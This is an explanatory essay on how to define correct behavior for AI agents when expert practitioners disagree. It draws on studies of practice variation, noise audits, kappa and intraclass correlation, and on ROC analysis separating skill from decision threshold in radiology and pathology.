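# When expert practitioners disagree: deciding what counts as correct behavior for an AI agent

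## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Training and testing an AI agent that takes over a decision from skilled people requires a definition of the correct decision. Skilled people often treat the same case differently, and some of what they do is wrong. The record of their decisions is the obvious source for a definition, but it doesn't show which decisions were correct.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to decide which emergency patients should get antibiotics for pneumonia. Its records include two patients of about the same age, with the same cough and fever and a similar faint shadow on the chest X-ray. Two fully qualified radiologists (doctors who read such images) each read one of the X-rays. One reported pneumonia, and that patient went home with antibiotics. The other reported nothing, and that patient went home without them. These patients are invented, but the pattern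 is common enough that medical researchers have a name for it, practice variation. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where images are assigned to radiologists almost at random. They found that a patient's probability of a pneumonia diagnosis rose from 8.9% with a radiologist who seldom diagnoses it to 12.3% with one who often does.

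The hospital wants an AI agent, not just a program that prints a probability for a doctor to read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little to no human oversight. In the emergency department, the agent might open the image, look up the patient's history, order a further test and enter the prescription.

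The hospital's files are an operational log, which records the situations practitioners faced, the actions they took and sometimes what happened afterward. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) covers a different kind of log, the record of an agent's own steps during a test. The paper describes a benchmark, the usual kind of test for an agent, as a collection of tasks and solutions. The solutions are the answer key, which is whatever a tester scores the agent's behavior against. For each case, an answer key can hold one answer, a set of acceptable answers, the distribution of answers from a group of experts, or an outcome, such as whether the patient came back ill.

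### What goes wrong when the log is the answer key

The log itself is the answer key that takes the least work, because nobody has to make new judgments. A tester hides the logged action, lets the agent decide, and counts how often the two match. But to get a perfect score, an agent has to repeat every logged action, including the mistakes. It loses a point for each departure, whether its choice was worse, equally good or better. For example, it loses a point for catching a pneumonia that the radiologist missed.

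This can matter a lot, as in a virtual urgent care clinic that uses an AI system made by K Health. The system questions patients by chat and recommends a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the system's recommendations with the physicians' for 461 visits. The diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals all agreed in 56.8% of visits, and only these counted as matches. A tester who stopped there and counted every mismatch as an AI error would have put the system's error rate at 43.2%.

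Zeltzer and colleagues then had experienced physicians grade both sets of decisions. The graders rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest. In about 13% of visits, they gave the AI the top grade and judged the treating physician's decision inadequate or potentially harmful. A score based on matching the physician's decision would count visits like these as AI errors. In about 5% of visits, the graders gave both the same failing grade.

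The size of the AI's lead deserves some caution. The graders knew which recommendation came from the AI, K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the grading, and the sample left out visits in which the system had too little confidence to make a recommendation. Some of the mismatches also arose because patients told the physician things they had not told the chat program. The match rate is also less reliable because the physicians could have read the AI's recommendation before deciding. Even with these limitations, matching fails as a score because some departures from the log were improvements.

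The same reservation applies to much larger samples. In 60.9% of 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose the diagnosis that an AI system had ranked first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, treats that figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy, because the clinician's choice "was not an independent reference standard".

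In fields that lack medicine's habit of second opinions, an error in the answer key can go unnoticed for years. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, set coding agents to rebuild seven stages of a software pipeline that analyzes fruit fly behavior, and they describe deciding what counts as correct as a central challenge of the work. Several stages had no independent labels, so the researchers used the scientists' own program as the answer key and passed an agent only if all its outputs stayed within a set tolerance of the program's. On one stage the agents kept failing on particular recordings, and the researchers found that the answer key had flipped the coordinates in them. Work on another stage revealed a bug in how the reference code computed angles, and mistakes in the scientists' definitions that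 had survived several rounds of peer review.

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. Casper and colleagues gloss the two as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A high match with the log verifies that the agent behaves like the people in the log, but it doesn't establish whether anybody should want that behavior.

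### Three meanings of "correct"

Much of the confusion comes from the word itself, which people use in at least three ways.

"Correct" can mean what practitioners do. In this sense, what is correct is a factual question. With a good enough log, we can answer it by looking up what the radiologists in a hospital reported for similar patients. If their reports differ, the answer is the proportion of each, such as seven reports of pneumonia in ten. A hospital manager forecasting next winter's demand for antibiotics needs these proportions, including the mistaken reports.

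"Correct" can also mean what a competent practitioner could defend. The standard then comes from guidelines, training and the judgment of peers who review the case afresh, not from the log. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (Shashar, Codish and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes practice variation, which compares physicians with one another, from claims of overuse or underuse, which compare a physician with a standard of care. Whether two physicians agree therefore doesn't establish whether either meets the standard.

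The number of actions a competent practitioner could defend depends on the case. Shashar and colleagues contrast a patient whose heart tracing shows a major heart attack, whom any physician must send to hospital, with a patient who complains of general weakness. Weakness has many possible causes, and a physician may reasonably decide to order a thyroid test or not. A case's acceptable set is all the actions a competent practitioner could defend, so the set has one member for the heart attack and several for the weakness.

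An answer key that lists only one action for a case of the second kind will mark good work as wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that tests agents on ordinary desktop computer tasks. Human reviewers checked the test scripts' verdicts and found no run that the scripts had wrongly passed. They did find successful runs that the scripts had failed, partly because a script accepted only one solution where the task allowed several.

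Finally, correct can mean whatever has the best expected result, even if it sometimes turns out badly. Suppose that missing a pneumonia is seven times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who does not need them, and that a patient's symptoms and X-ray put the chance of pneumonia at 2%. If we count the harm of one needless treatment as 1, the expected harm is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 from leaving the patient untreated and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from treating. Not treating is therefore correct, even for the two in every hundred such patients who come back ill. Applying this meaning requires the probability of each outcome under each action and a view on how bad each outcome would be, and a log of actions contains neither.

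An agent can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. If the physicians in a clinic routinely prescribe antibiotics for viral colds, an agent that does the same is correct by the standard of practice, but the graders in the urgent care study would mark its decision inadequate. An agent that orders the thyroid test when the logged physician did not departs from the log, but its decision is defensible. The awkward case is an agent that relies on a faint pattern in X-rays that no radiologist uses. Its decisions might give patients the best expected result even though they match nobody's practice and a panel of radiologists might be unable to defend them.

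### Imitating, aggregating and exceeding the experts

Each meaning has a strategy that goes with it, although the fit is loose.

Imitation aims at what practitioners do. Developers train the agent to reproduce the actions experts took in the situations they faced. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, set out the simplest version, behavioral cloning. Each record pairs a situation x with the expert's action a*, and the action serves as the label. Training then searches for the settings θ of the agent's decision rule π that make the average loss

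L(x, a*, π_θ)

as small as possible over the records, where the loss measures how far the agent's action lies from the expert's. Only the distance from a* enters the formula, so the agent gains nothing in training by finding an action better than a*.

Aggregation combines the judgments of several experts into one answer, for instance by majority vote, or into one distribution. It is well suited to judging which answers a competent practitioner could defend. If nine out of ten radiologists report pneumonia, that is decent evidence that the profession would defend the diagnosis. If they split evenly, both reports may belong in the acceptable set. The evidence is indirect, since experts who trained together can share a mistake. People also aggregate judgments to get closer to the truth than a single expert would.

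Exceeding the experts means achieving better results than the best individual expert on the same cases, by a measure other than agreement with experts. This goal corresponds to defining correct behavior as the decision with the best expected result. Gawas and colleagues define regret as the cost of the agent's decision minus the cost of the expert's, calculated after the uncertain events have happened. In their setting regret is never negative, because the expert is a solver that is given the true values of the quantities the agent has to predict. Human practitioners don't know those values in advance, so an agent's average regret against them can be negative. An agent exceeds the experts if its average regret is negative even against the best of them.

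To observe this, a tester needs an answer key that does not come from the experts in question. In the fruit-fly study, Horstmann and colleagues had labeled data for some stages, including locating points on the fly's body and recognizing when it walks, so they could score the scientists' program and the agent's program against the same labels. Several of the agents' programs equaled or beat the scientists' on these stages. Human experts made the labels, so this comparison still depends on human judgment, but it does not depend on the program the agents were competing with. On the stages where the scientists' program was itself the key, a better program could at best have passed, and it might have failed for being different.

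### Three experts and 1,000 patients

In an invented example, three experts, A, B and C, each judge the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia and 900 do not. The experts can differ in how well they read an X-ray and in how strong the signs must be before they treat. A treats 90 of the sick patients and 45 of the healthy ones, B treats 80 of the sick and 18 of the healthy, and C treats 80 of the sick and 117 of the healthy.

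To compare them one has to put the two kinds of error on a single scale. Let a missed case count as much as seven needless treatments, so that

cost = 7 × (sick patients left untreated) + (healthy patients treated).

A leaves 10 sick patients untreated and treats 45 healthy ones, so its total is 7 × 10 + 45 = 115. B's total is 7 × 20 + 18 = 158, and C's is 7 × 20 + 117 = 257. For comparison, the total would be 700 for treating nobody and 900 for treating everybody.

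| Expert | Sick, treated | Sick, untreated | Healthy, treated | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 115 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 18 | 80% | 2% | 158 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 117 | 80% | 13% | 257 |

The weight of seven is close to an estimate from real decisions. Chan and colleagues fitted a model to the radiologists' diagnoses and concluded that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with most radiologists between 5.60 and 7.91. These figures describe how radiologists appear to weigh the two errors, not how much harm the errors do, and a hospital could defend a different weight.

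Two of the columns come from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of real signals to which the observer answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise trials that get the same answer. In *Examining interhemispheric processing and task demand in lexical decision-making*, people judge whether a string of letters is a word, so a "yes" to a word is a hit and a "yes" to a nonword is a false alarm. In the pneumonia example, the hit rate is the share of sick patients the expert treats (90 out of 100 for A), and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients the expert treats (45 out of 900 for A). These are often called the "true positive rate" and "false positive rate" in medical and economic writing.

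The denominators are easy to mix up. A treats 5% of healthy patients (the false-alarm rate), yet a third of the patients A treats are healthy (45 of 135), because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one. Chan and colleagues calculate a "miss rate" over all of a radiologist's patients, not only the sick ones, so A's miss rate is 1% even though A misses 10% of the pneumonias.

A hospital could not fill in the whole table from its own log. Chan and colleagues point out that once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. From the log, the hospital would know how many patients each expert treated, but not how many of those patients had pneumonia. In the example, the true condition of all 1,000 patients is known by assumption.

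## Measuring how much experts disagree

A hospital can measure how much its radiologists disagree by giving several of them the same X-rays and comparing their reports. It does not need to know which patients had pneumonia. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, and calls an exercise that measures it a noise audit.

Their best-known example comes from the courts. In a 1981 study, researchers asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the defendants in the same 16 invented cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average, according to an essay by the three authors quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2021). The judges were unanimous on a prison term in only three of the 16 cases, UChicago News reports. Agreement may have been easier than usual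 because the written descriptions left out the distracting detail of a real trial.

### Running a noise audit

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recommends a noise audit for organizations whose employees, such as emergency physicians or insurance underwriters, do interchangeable work. Differences between employees aren't noise when the organization wants them, as when a hospital sends children's X-rays to a specialist because she reads them differently from her colleagues. Kahneman also points out that noise is a property of a set of judgments and can't be identified in a single one, so a tester can't go through a log and pick out the noisy decisions.

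To audit its radiologists, the hospital would draw a random sample of X-rays from the ordinary workload and remove the original reports. Each radiologist would then read every X-ray alone, with the patient history that normally comes with it. The hospital would later show them some of the X-rays again without warning, after enough time for the radiologists to forget them. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, a study of breast cancer, a pathologist reread slides after eight weeks without seeing the first readings.

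The scatter in experts' judgments has three parts. Level noise is the difference between experts' averages, as when one radiologist consistently gives higher ratings than another. Pattern noise is the scatter that remains because experts react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is the difference between one expert's judgments of the same case at different times.

In an invented audit, radiologists D, E and F each read three X-rays twice, rating the chance of pneumonia from 0 to 100 each time. The table gives the average of each radiologist's two ratings for each X-ray.

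| | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray 1 | 23 | 11 | 26 | 20 |
| X-ray 2 | 34 | 49 | 37 | 40 |
| X-ray 3 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Average | 34 | 40 | 46 | 40 |

D's average is 6 points below the group's and F's is 6 points above, so the variance due to level noise is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24. If level were the only difference, D would have given X-ray 1 a rating of 14, which is the average of 20 minus 6. D actually gave it 23, or 9 points more. E gave it 9 points less than E's level predicts. Six of the nine ratings are off by 9 points in this way and three are not off at all, so the variance due to pattern noise is 6 × 81 / 9 = 54. Suppose finally that the two readings behind each figure were 4 points above it and 4 points below it. Occasion noise then adds 16, and the total is

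24 (level) + 54 (pattern) + 16 (occasion) = 94,

which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 9.7 points. (In a real audit the average of two readings still contains some occasion noise, which inflates the figure for pattern noise, and the analyst has to correct for this.) The hospital could tell D that her ratings run low and F that his run high, but even if both adjusted perfectly, about three-quarters of the variance would remain.

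The invented numbers follow a common finding. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes pattern noise as the largest of the three in many cases. What looks like pattern noise might just be occasion noise, since a radiologist who rates an image oddly once might not do so again. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (Wang, Manassi and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this with 13 radiologists. Each radiologist saw a simulated tumor for half a second on a real mammogram, then adjusted a second shape until it seemed to match. The researchers split each radiologist's errors at random into two halves and checked whether the same shapes produced the same errors in both.

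The correlation between errors was 0.37 within a radiologist and 0.22 between radiologists. If the errors had been random, both correlations would have been near zero, and if they had all come from a misperception that everyone shared, the two would have been equal. The radiologists therefore had some stable personal biases and some shared ones. But the task was matching artificial shapes, so we can't tell from it how much these biases affect diagnoses.

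An audit can't detect errors that all the experts share. If D, E and F all miss the same faint sign, they agree perfectly and the audit shows no noise, but an answer key based on their judgments would contain the error.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which experts give the same answer. With more than two experts, the share depends on whether one counts agreement among all of them or between pairs. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored lung tumors for a protein marker. All three agreed in 62% of 199 cases, while pairs of them agreed 75% of the time.

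A bigger problem is that experts can often agree by chance, especially when what they're looking for is rare. Suppose D and E each read the same 100 X-rays and each report pneumonia in 10.

| | E: pneumonia | E: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: pneumonia | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| D: no pneumonia | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 patients, so raw agreement is 88%, which sounds reassuring. But if both had ignored the X-rays and reported pneumonia at random one time in ten, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of patients. Cohen's kappa measures how far two experts get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

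κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The hospital would care about the low value here because it reflects that both radiologists reported pneumonia in only four of the 16 patients in whom at least one did.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common each answer is. If D and E had each reported pneumonia in half of the patients and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for checking breast tissue during surgery, two pathologists agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a specimen was suitable for reading (kappa 0.65) and 97.3% of the time on whether it contained a tumor (kappa 0.94). The question with the higher raw agreement had the much lower kappa.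 Publishing the full table is safest, because readers can work out both raw agreement and kappa from it.

Ratings on a scale call for a different statistic, because 60 and 61 are not a disagreement in the way that "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + noise variance).

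In the invented audit, the three X-rays average 20, 40 and 60, so the variance between cases is about 267. The ICC is therefore 267 / (267 + 94) = 0.74. Some researchers leave level noise out of the denominator, which raises the ICC to 0.79. They reason that experts who rank cases identically are consistent even if one always rates higher. But level noise belongs in the denominator for an agent that prescribes once a rating passes a fixed cutoff, because a constant shift of a few points changes who gets treated.

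### Pathologists reading the same biopsies

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015) reports what amounts to a large noise audit. Elmore, Longton and colleagues recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states and gave each of them 60 slides from a set of 240, one slide per biopsy. A panel of three specialists had already read all 240 slides separately, then settled their differences in discussion. Of the participants' 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the panel's.

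The pathologists agreed with the panel in 96% of readings for invasive cancer and 87% for harmless tissue, but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. In 35% of the atypia readings the pathologist gave a less serious diagnosis than the panel, and in 17% a more serious one. The pathologists had some sense of when their diagnoses were uncertain, matching the panel in 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder.

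These rates measure agreement with a panel, not accuracy. The panel members were unanimous on only 75% of slides before they discussed them. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. Pathologists can also normally look at more slides from the same biopsy and order further stains, which may settle some of the doubtful cases.

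The overall figure also depends heavily on the choice of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but makes up only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that the panel would have confirmed 92.3% of diagnoses when researchers reweighted the results to match the ordinary mix. A tester can make the same experts look unreliable or nearly interchangeable by changing the share of hard cases, so an agreement rate means little without a description of the sample.

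Some pathologists also read their slides a second time, at least nine months later. On atypia, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites this result as a sign of how large occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, can be. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so sending every slide to the same person would have reduced disagreement on these slides only from 57% to 47%. If an answer key relies on one pathologist's single reading of such a slide, its answer depends largely on what that person happened to think that day.

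### Physicians grading an AI system's answers

Disagreement also affects benchmarks whose answer keys come from people. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in the labels of two such benchmarks to change estimates of how well people and ChatGPT perform.

Borgohain and Mariathas did a much larger analysis of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for conversations about health. Each case consists of a conversation, an AI model's response and a criterion for judging the response, such as one about referring emergencies. Physicians marked the criterion as met or not met. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 cases, using 34 criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians would have agreed by chance on about 65% of cases. They agreed on 77.5%, which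 gives a kappa of about 0.36.

The researchers then split the variance in the labels by source. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4%, which means level noise was small. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. A few graders were unusually strict or lenient, but removing the votes of the seven most extreme lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. This suggests that finding and removing harsh graders would do little to fix a benchmark.

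Borgohain and Mariathas equate the remaining 81.8% of the variance with pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual response. The variance between responses that plainly meet a criterion and those that plainly don't ends up in the remainder, even when every physician agrees. The published figures allow a rough correction. With labels of 1 and 0 and two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the variance, which is still the largest component by a wide margin, and roughly a quarter of that 81.8% is real differences between responses.

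Most attempts to predict where physicians would disagree failed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their rate of disagreement. A statistical model that used features such as response length ranked a case where physicians disagreed above one where they agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the full text did no better than guessing.

Missing information was the most useful clue to when graders would disagree. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). When the only uncertainty was medical ambiguity that no further question to the patient would resolve, they disagreed on 13.4%, indistinguishable from the rate with no uncertainty.

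This result is encouraging for people who write test cases, because they can add missing facts but cannot settle open questions in medicine. I would not rely on it too heavily, though.

The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody has added the missing context to see whether graders then agree more. The physicians were also judging responses rather than choosing treatments, so two physicians who would treat an ambiguous case differently may still agree that a response explained the options well.

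The data are also limited because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed there was no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. More gradings per case will average out occasion noise, but if most of the scatter is pattern noise, they will reveal a lasting difference of opinion, and the answer key may need to hold more than one answer. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, by analogy with the pathologists, that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but only repeat gradings by the same physicians would show the actual share.

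### What an ordinary log can show

Most organizations have only a log in which one expert handled each case once, rather than an audit. The study of practice variation began with records of this kind. *Attributing practice variation by its sources* (Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to 1937, when J. Alison Glover reported unexplained differences in tonsillectomy rates among British schoolchildren. John Wennberg of the Dartmouth Institute, whom many regard as the field's pioneer, is known for comparing small geographic areas. People in neighboring areas should need roughly the same amount of surgery, so a large gap in rates suggests that the doctors differ more than the patients do.

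Later studies compared individual physicians instead of areas. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) used insurance claims to compare 8,788 physicians within five US metropolitan areas. It examined 14 clinical situations in which guidelines indicate what better care looks like, and sorted the physicians in each area into fifths. The ranges below cover the five areas.

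| Situation | Fifth closest to guidelines | Fifth furthest from guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests per 100 patient-years, stable coronary disease | 5.4–7.4 | 21.7–37.2 |
| Cesarean delivery, low-risk pregnancy | 5.0–17.3% | 51.0–61.5% |
| Keyhole joint surgery, new hip or knee osteoarthritis | 2.1–3.4% | 25.5–30.7% |
| Spinal fusion, low back pain | 5.6–22.5% | 57.3–79.2% |

Randomized trials have found that the joint surgery does not help such patients, but an agent that learned from the last fifth of surgeons would recommend it to more than a quarter of those patients.

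Ranking physicians by their rates and comparing the extremes would show a gap even if they all practiced identically, because some would have had an unusual run of patients. Song and colleagues reduced this effect by leaving out physicians with fewer than ten patients and by using a model that pulls uncertain rates toward the average. They also adjusted for patients' age, sex, diagnoses and neighborhood, which hardly changed the gaps. But claims don't include how much pain a patient was in or what she wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how much of the variation was due to physicians.

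Differences in case mix, meaning the kinds of patients each expert sees, can make experts who fully agree appear to disagree. Suppose physicians G and H each treat 80% of patients with severe signs and 5% of patients with mild ones, but severe cases make up 30% of G's patients and 10% of H's. G then treats 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5% of patients, and H treats 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. In the log, G treats more than twice as often as H, even though they follow the same rule. Case mix can also hide disagreement if the physician with the sicker patients is more reluctant to treat.

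If the log records severity, an analyst can compare G and H separately on severe and mild cases, and the gap disappears. Many studies don't make this kind of correction. Vink, de Bekker and colleagues (2020), in *Design characteristics of studies on medical practice variation of caesarean section rates*, reviewed 284 studies and found that 31% corrected for case mix and 2% took account of what patients wanted. Without both, researchers cannot distinguish unwarranted variation from variation that serves patients. Correcting for case mix substantially changed the rates of individual providers and hospitals but had little effect on those of whole regions. An agent's developers usually work with the records of individual experts, so differences in case mix are more likely to distort their comparisons.

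A log can also miss disagreement that arises before its first entry. Schippa and colleagues studied varicose vein treatment among about 5 million people with the same Dutch insurer. In the Netherlands, patients need a family doctor's referral to see a specialist. The study measured regional variation by dividing the standard deviation of regional rates by their mean. After adjustment for rough measures of need and preference, this ratio was 0.87–0.96 across analyses for the chance of seeing a specialist at all, but only 0.14–0.25 for the chance of treatment once there. A log from the specialists' clinics would make practice look fairly uniform, because most of the variation arose before patients arrived.

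Random assignment removes the problem of case mix, and the veterans' hospitals that Chan and colleagues studied came close to it. But a log still gives only each radiologist's overall rate. If two radiologists with the low and high diagnosis rates from that study, 8.9% and 12.3%, had read the same X-rays, they would have disagreed on at least 3.4% of them. That minimum assumes the second radiologist flagged everyone the first did, plus some others. If they never flagged the same patient, they would have disagreed on 21.2%. The log can't show where between these limits the actual figure lies, or whether the two differ in skill or in how readily they act. In the kappa example, D and E each reported pneumonia in exactly 10% of patients, so a log would have shown no difference between them.

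Some logs contain a few cases that two experts judged, such as second opinions and transfers between hospitals. These are a poor substitute for an audit, because people usually request second opinions on difficult cases, and the second expert has often read the first one's report. Sending a random sample of ordinary cases to a second reader who cannot see the first report avoids both problems. Measuring occasion noise also requires sending some of those cases back to the first reader.

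## Finding out why experts disagree

Two radiologists may report pneumonia at different rates because they differ in skill, in how readily they report it, or in the patients they see. The person who writes the answer key has to know the reason, because the key should leave out mistakes that come from reading X-rays badly, but a difference in patients may not involve any mistakes.

### Six possible causes

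The simplest reason experts disagree is that their cases have different needs. In the earlier example of two physicians who follow the same rule, G treated more than twice as often as H because more of G's patients were severely ill. Patients can also want different things. One woman with early breast cancer may want only the lump removed, while another with the same cancer prefers to have the whole breast removed. Their surgeons will be right to do different operations.

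Experts may also work from different information, as when only one of two radiologists can see last year's X-ray. Missing context was the most useful clue to disagreement among the physicians who graded HealthBench responses. But experts with the same information can still disagree. In *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* (2026), readers looked for bone infection in the same foot X-rays and differed widely in accuracy. Later X-rays of the same feet helped the non-radiologists more than the radiologists. The radiologists may have already spotted signs in the first X-ray that the others saw only once they became obvious, though the paper presents this explanation as speculative.

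Two experts who agree on the probability that a patient has pneumonia can still act differently, because one may worry more about missing a case and the other about treating someone who doesn't have it. Money can change how experts weigh these errors. *Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2014) cites work by Gruber and colleagues, who found that cesarean deliveries become more common as the fee for them rises relative to the fee for a natural delivery.

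Experts can also differ in skill, meaning how well their reading separates the patients who need treatment from those who don't.

The remaining cause is local habit or resources. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024), a review of research on doctors' decisions, describes a study by Berndt and colleagues of antipsychotic drugs. Doctors typically wrote two-thirds of their antipsychotic prescriptions for a single drug, but their preferred drugs differed.

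### Warranted and unwarranted variation

*Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) defines variation in care as unwarranted when neither the type or severity of illness nor patients' preferences can explain it. It sorts care into three categories because the causes of unwarranted variation and the remedies differ between them.

Effective care has proven benefits and involves no serious trade-off for the patient, so nearly everyone eligible should get it. *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, a later article in the BMJ, puts the right rate at 100% of the patients who need the treatment according to guidelines. Wennberg's example is beta blockers after a heart attack. In the 37 US regions that contained the country's 50 top-ranked heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who left hospital with the drug ranged from fewer than 40% to 83%, so an agent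 that copied even the best region would undertreat patients.

Care is preference-sensitive when there are two or more acceptable options and the choice should depend on what the patient wants. Wennberg found that people in New Haven were more than twice as likely as people in Boston to have heart bypass surgery, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. The two populations were demographically similar and had nearly identical overall rates of surgery. Wennberg attributes the differences to the opinions of the doctors at the local teaching hospitals. If he is right, a log of the operations in either city would not show what its patients wanted.

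Supply-sensitive care, such as repeat visits and hospital stays for chronic illness, depends on how many doctors and beds a region has. Wennberg compared the care of elderly patients across regions served by leading hospitals. In their last six months of life, patients had fewer than four specialist consultations each in some regions and 23 in others. Doctors tend to fill their appointments and may not know that local capacity affects their decisions. An agent trained on their records could learn to admit more patients simply because the doctors it learned from had more beds.

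Evidence reviewed by Currie and MacLeod suggests that patients' wishes explain little of the regional variation in US medical care. Cutler and colleagues surveyed patients and physicians about written cases and concluded that the variation came mainly from physicians' beliefs about treatment, which clinical evidence often did not support. Finkelstein and colleagues followed Medicare patients who moved between regions and attributed about half of the variation to differences between patients, but mostly differences in health rather than preferences.

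Researchers can still apply the label "unwarranted" too quickly. In *What is quality in long covid care?*, Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues (2024) set out to reduce unwarranted variation among 10 UK clinics. When progress stalled on some topics, they began sitting in on consultations, 50 in all, and on team meetings that discussed 244 cases. The clinics became more alike in some respects, and the researchers could usually explain the remaining differences. The clinics had different histories and neighboring services, and many patients had other illnesses that made the standard advice a poor fit. Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that a map of variation makes variation look like a problem with a simple solution, and that reformers should understand the reasons for it before trying to remove it.

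The objection has force because researchers call a difference "unwarranted" when the patient needs and wishes they can measure don't explain it, so the label also covers differences with good reasons that nobody wrote down. But long covid is a favorable case for the objection, since there were no large trials of treatments when the study began. The objection does little to excuse low rates of beta blocker use. A reason for a difference also may not justify it. A clinic's history may explain why it has no doctor on staff without showing that this is good for patients.

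Greenhalgh and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing a clinic should review a sample of individual cases to see how staff adapted the guidelines to each patient. A developer writing an answer key can likewise review a sample of logged decisions and ask about the unusual ones before treating them as errors.

### Separating skill from threshold

Interviews are less useful for finding out whether experts disagree because they differ in skill or because they use different thresholds, since a radiologist who misreads X-rays usually won't know it. The standard tool for separating the two is a graph that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate.

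Suppose a radiologist ranks patients by how strong the signs of pneumonia look and treats everyone above a threshold. If the threshold is very high, she treats nobody, so her hit rate (the share of sick patients she treats) and her false alarm rate (the share of healthy patients she treats) are both zero. As she lowers the threshold, both rates rise until she treats everybody and both are 100%. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing would give a diagonal line, where the two rates are equal. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve, with more hits at the same false alarm rate, while changing the threshold only moves a radiologist along the curve she already has.

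A common way to estimate which curve an expert is on is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. (The formula assumes that the signs follow bell curves of equal width among sick and healthy patients.) In the three-expert example, A's rates of 90% and 5% give a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. B's 80% and 2% give 0.84 − (−2.05), also about 2.9, and C's 80% and 13% give 0.84 − (−1.13), about 2.0. A and B are therefore on nearly the same curve, and C is on a lower one.

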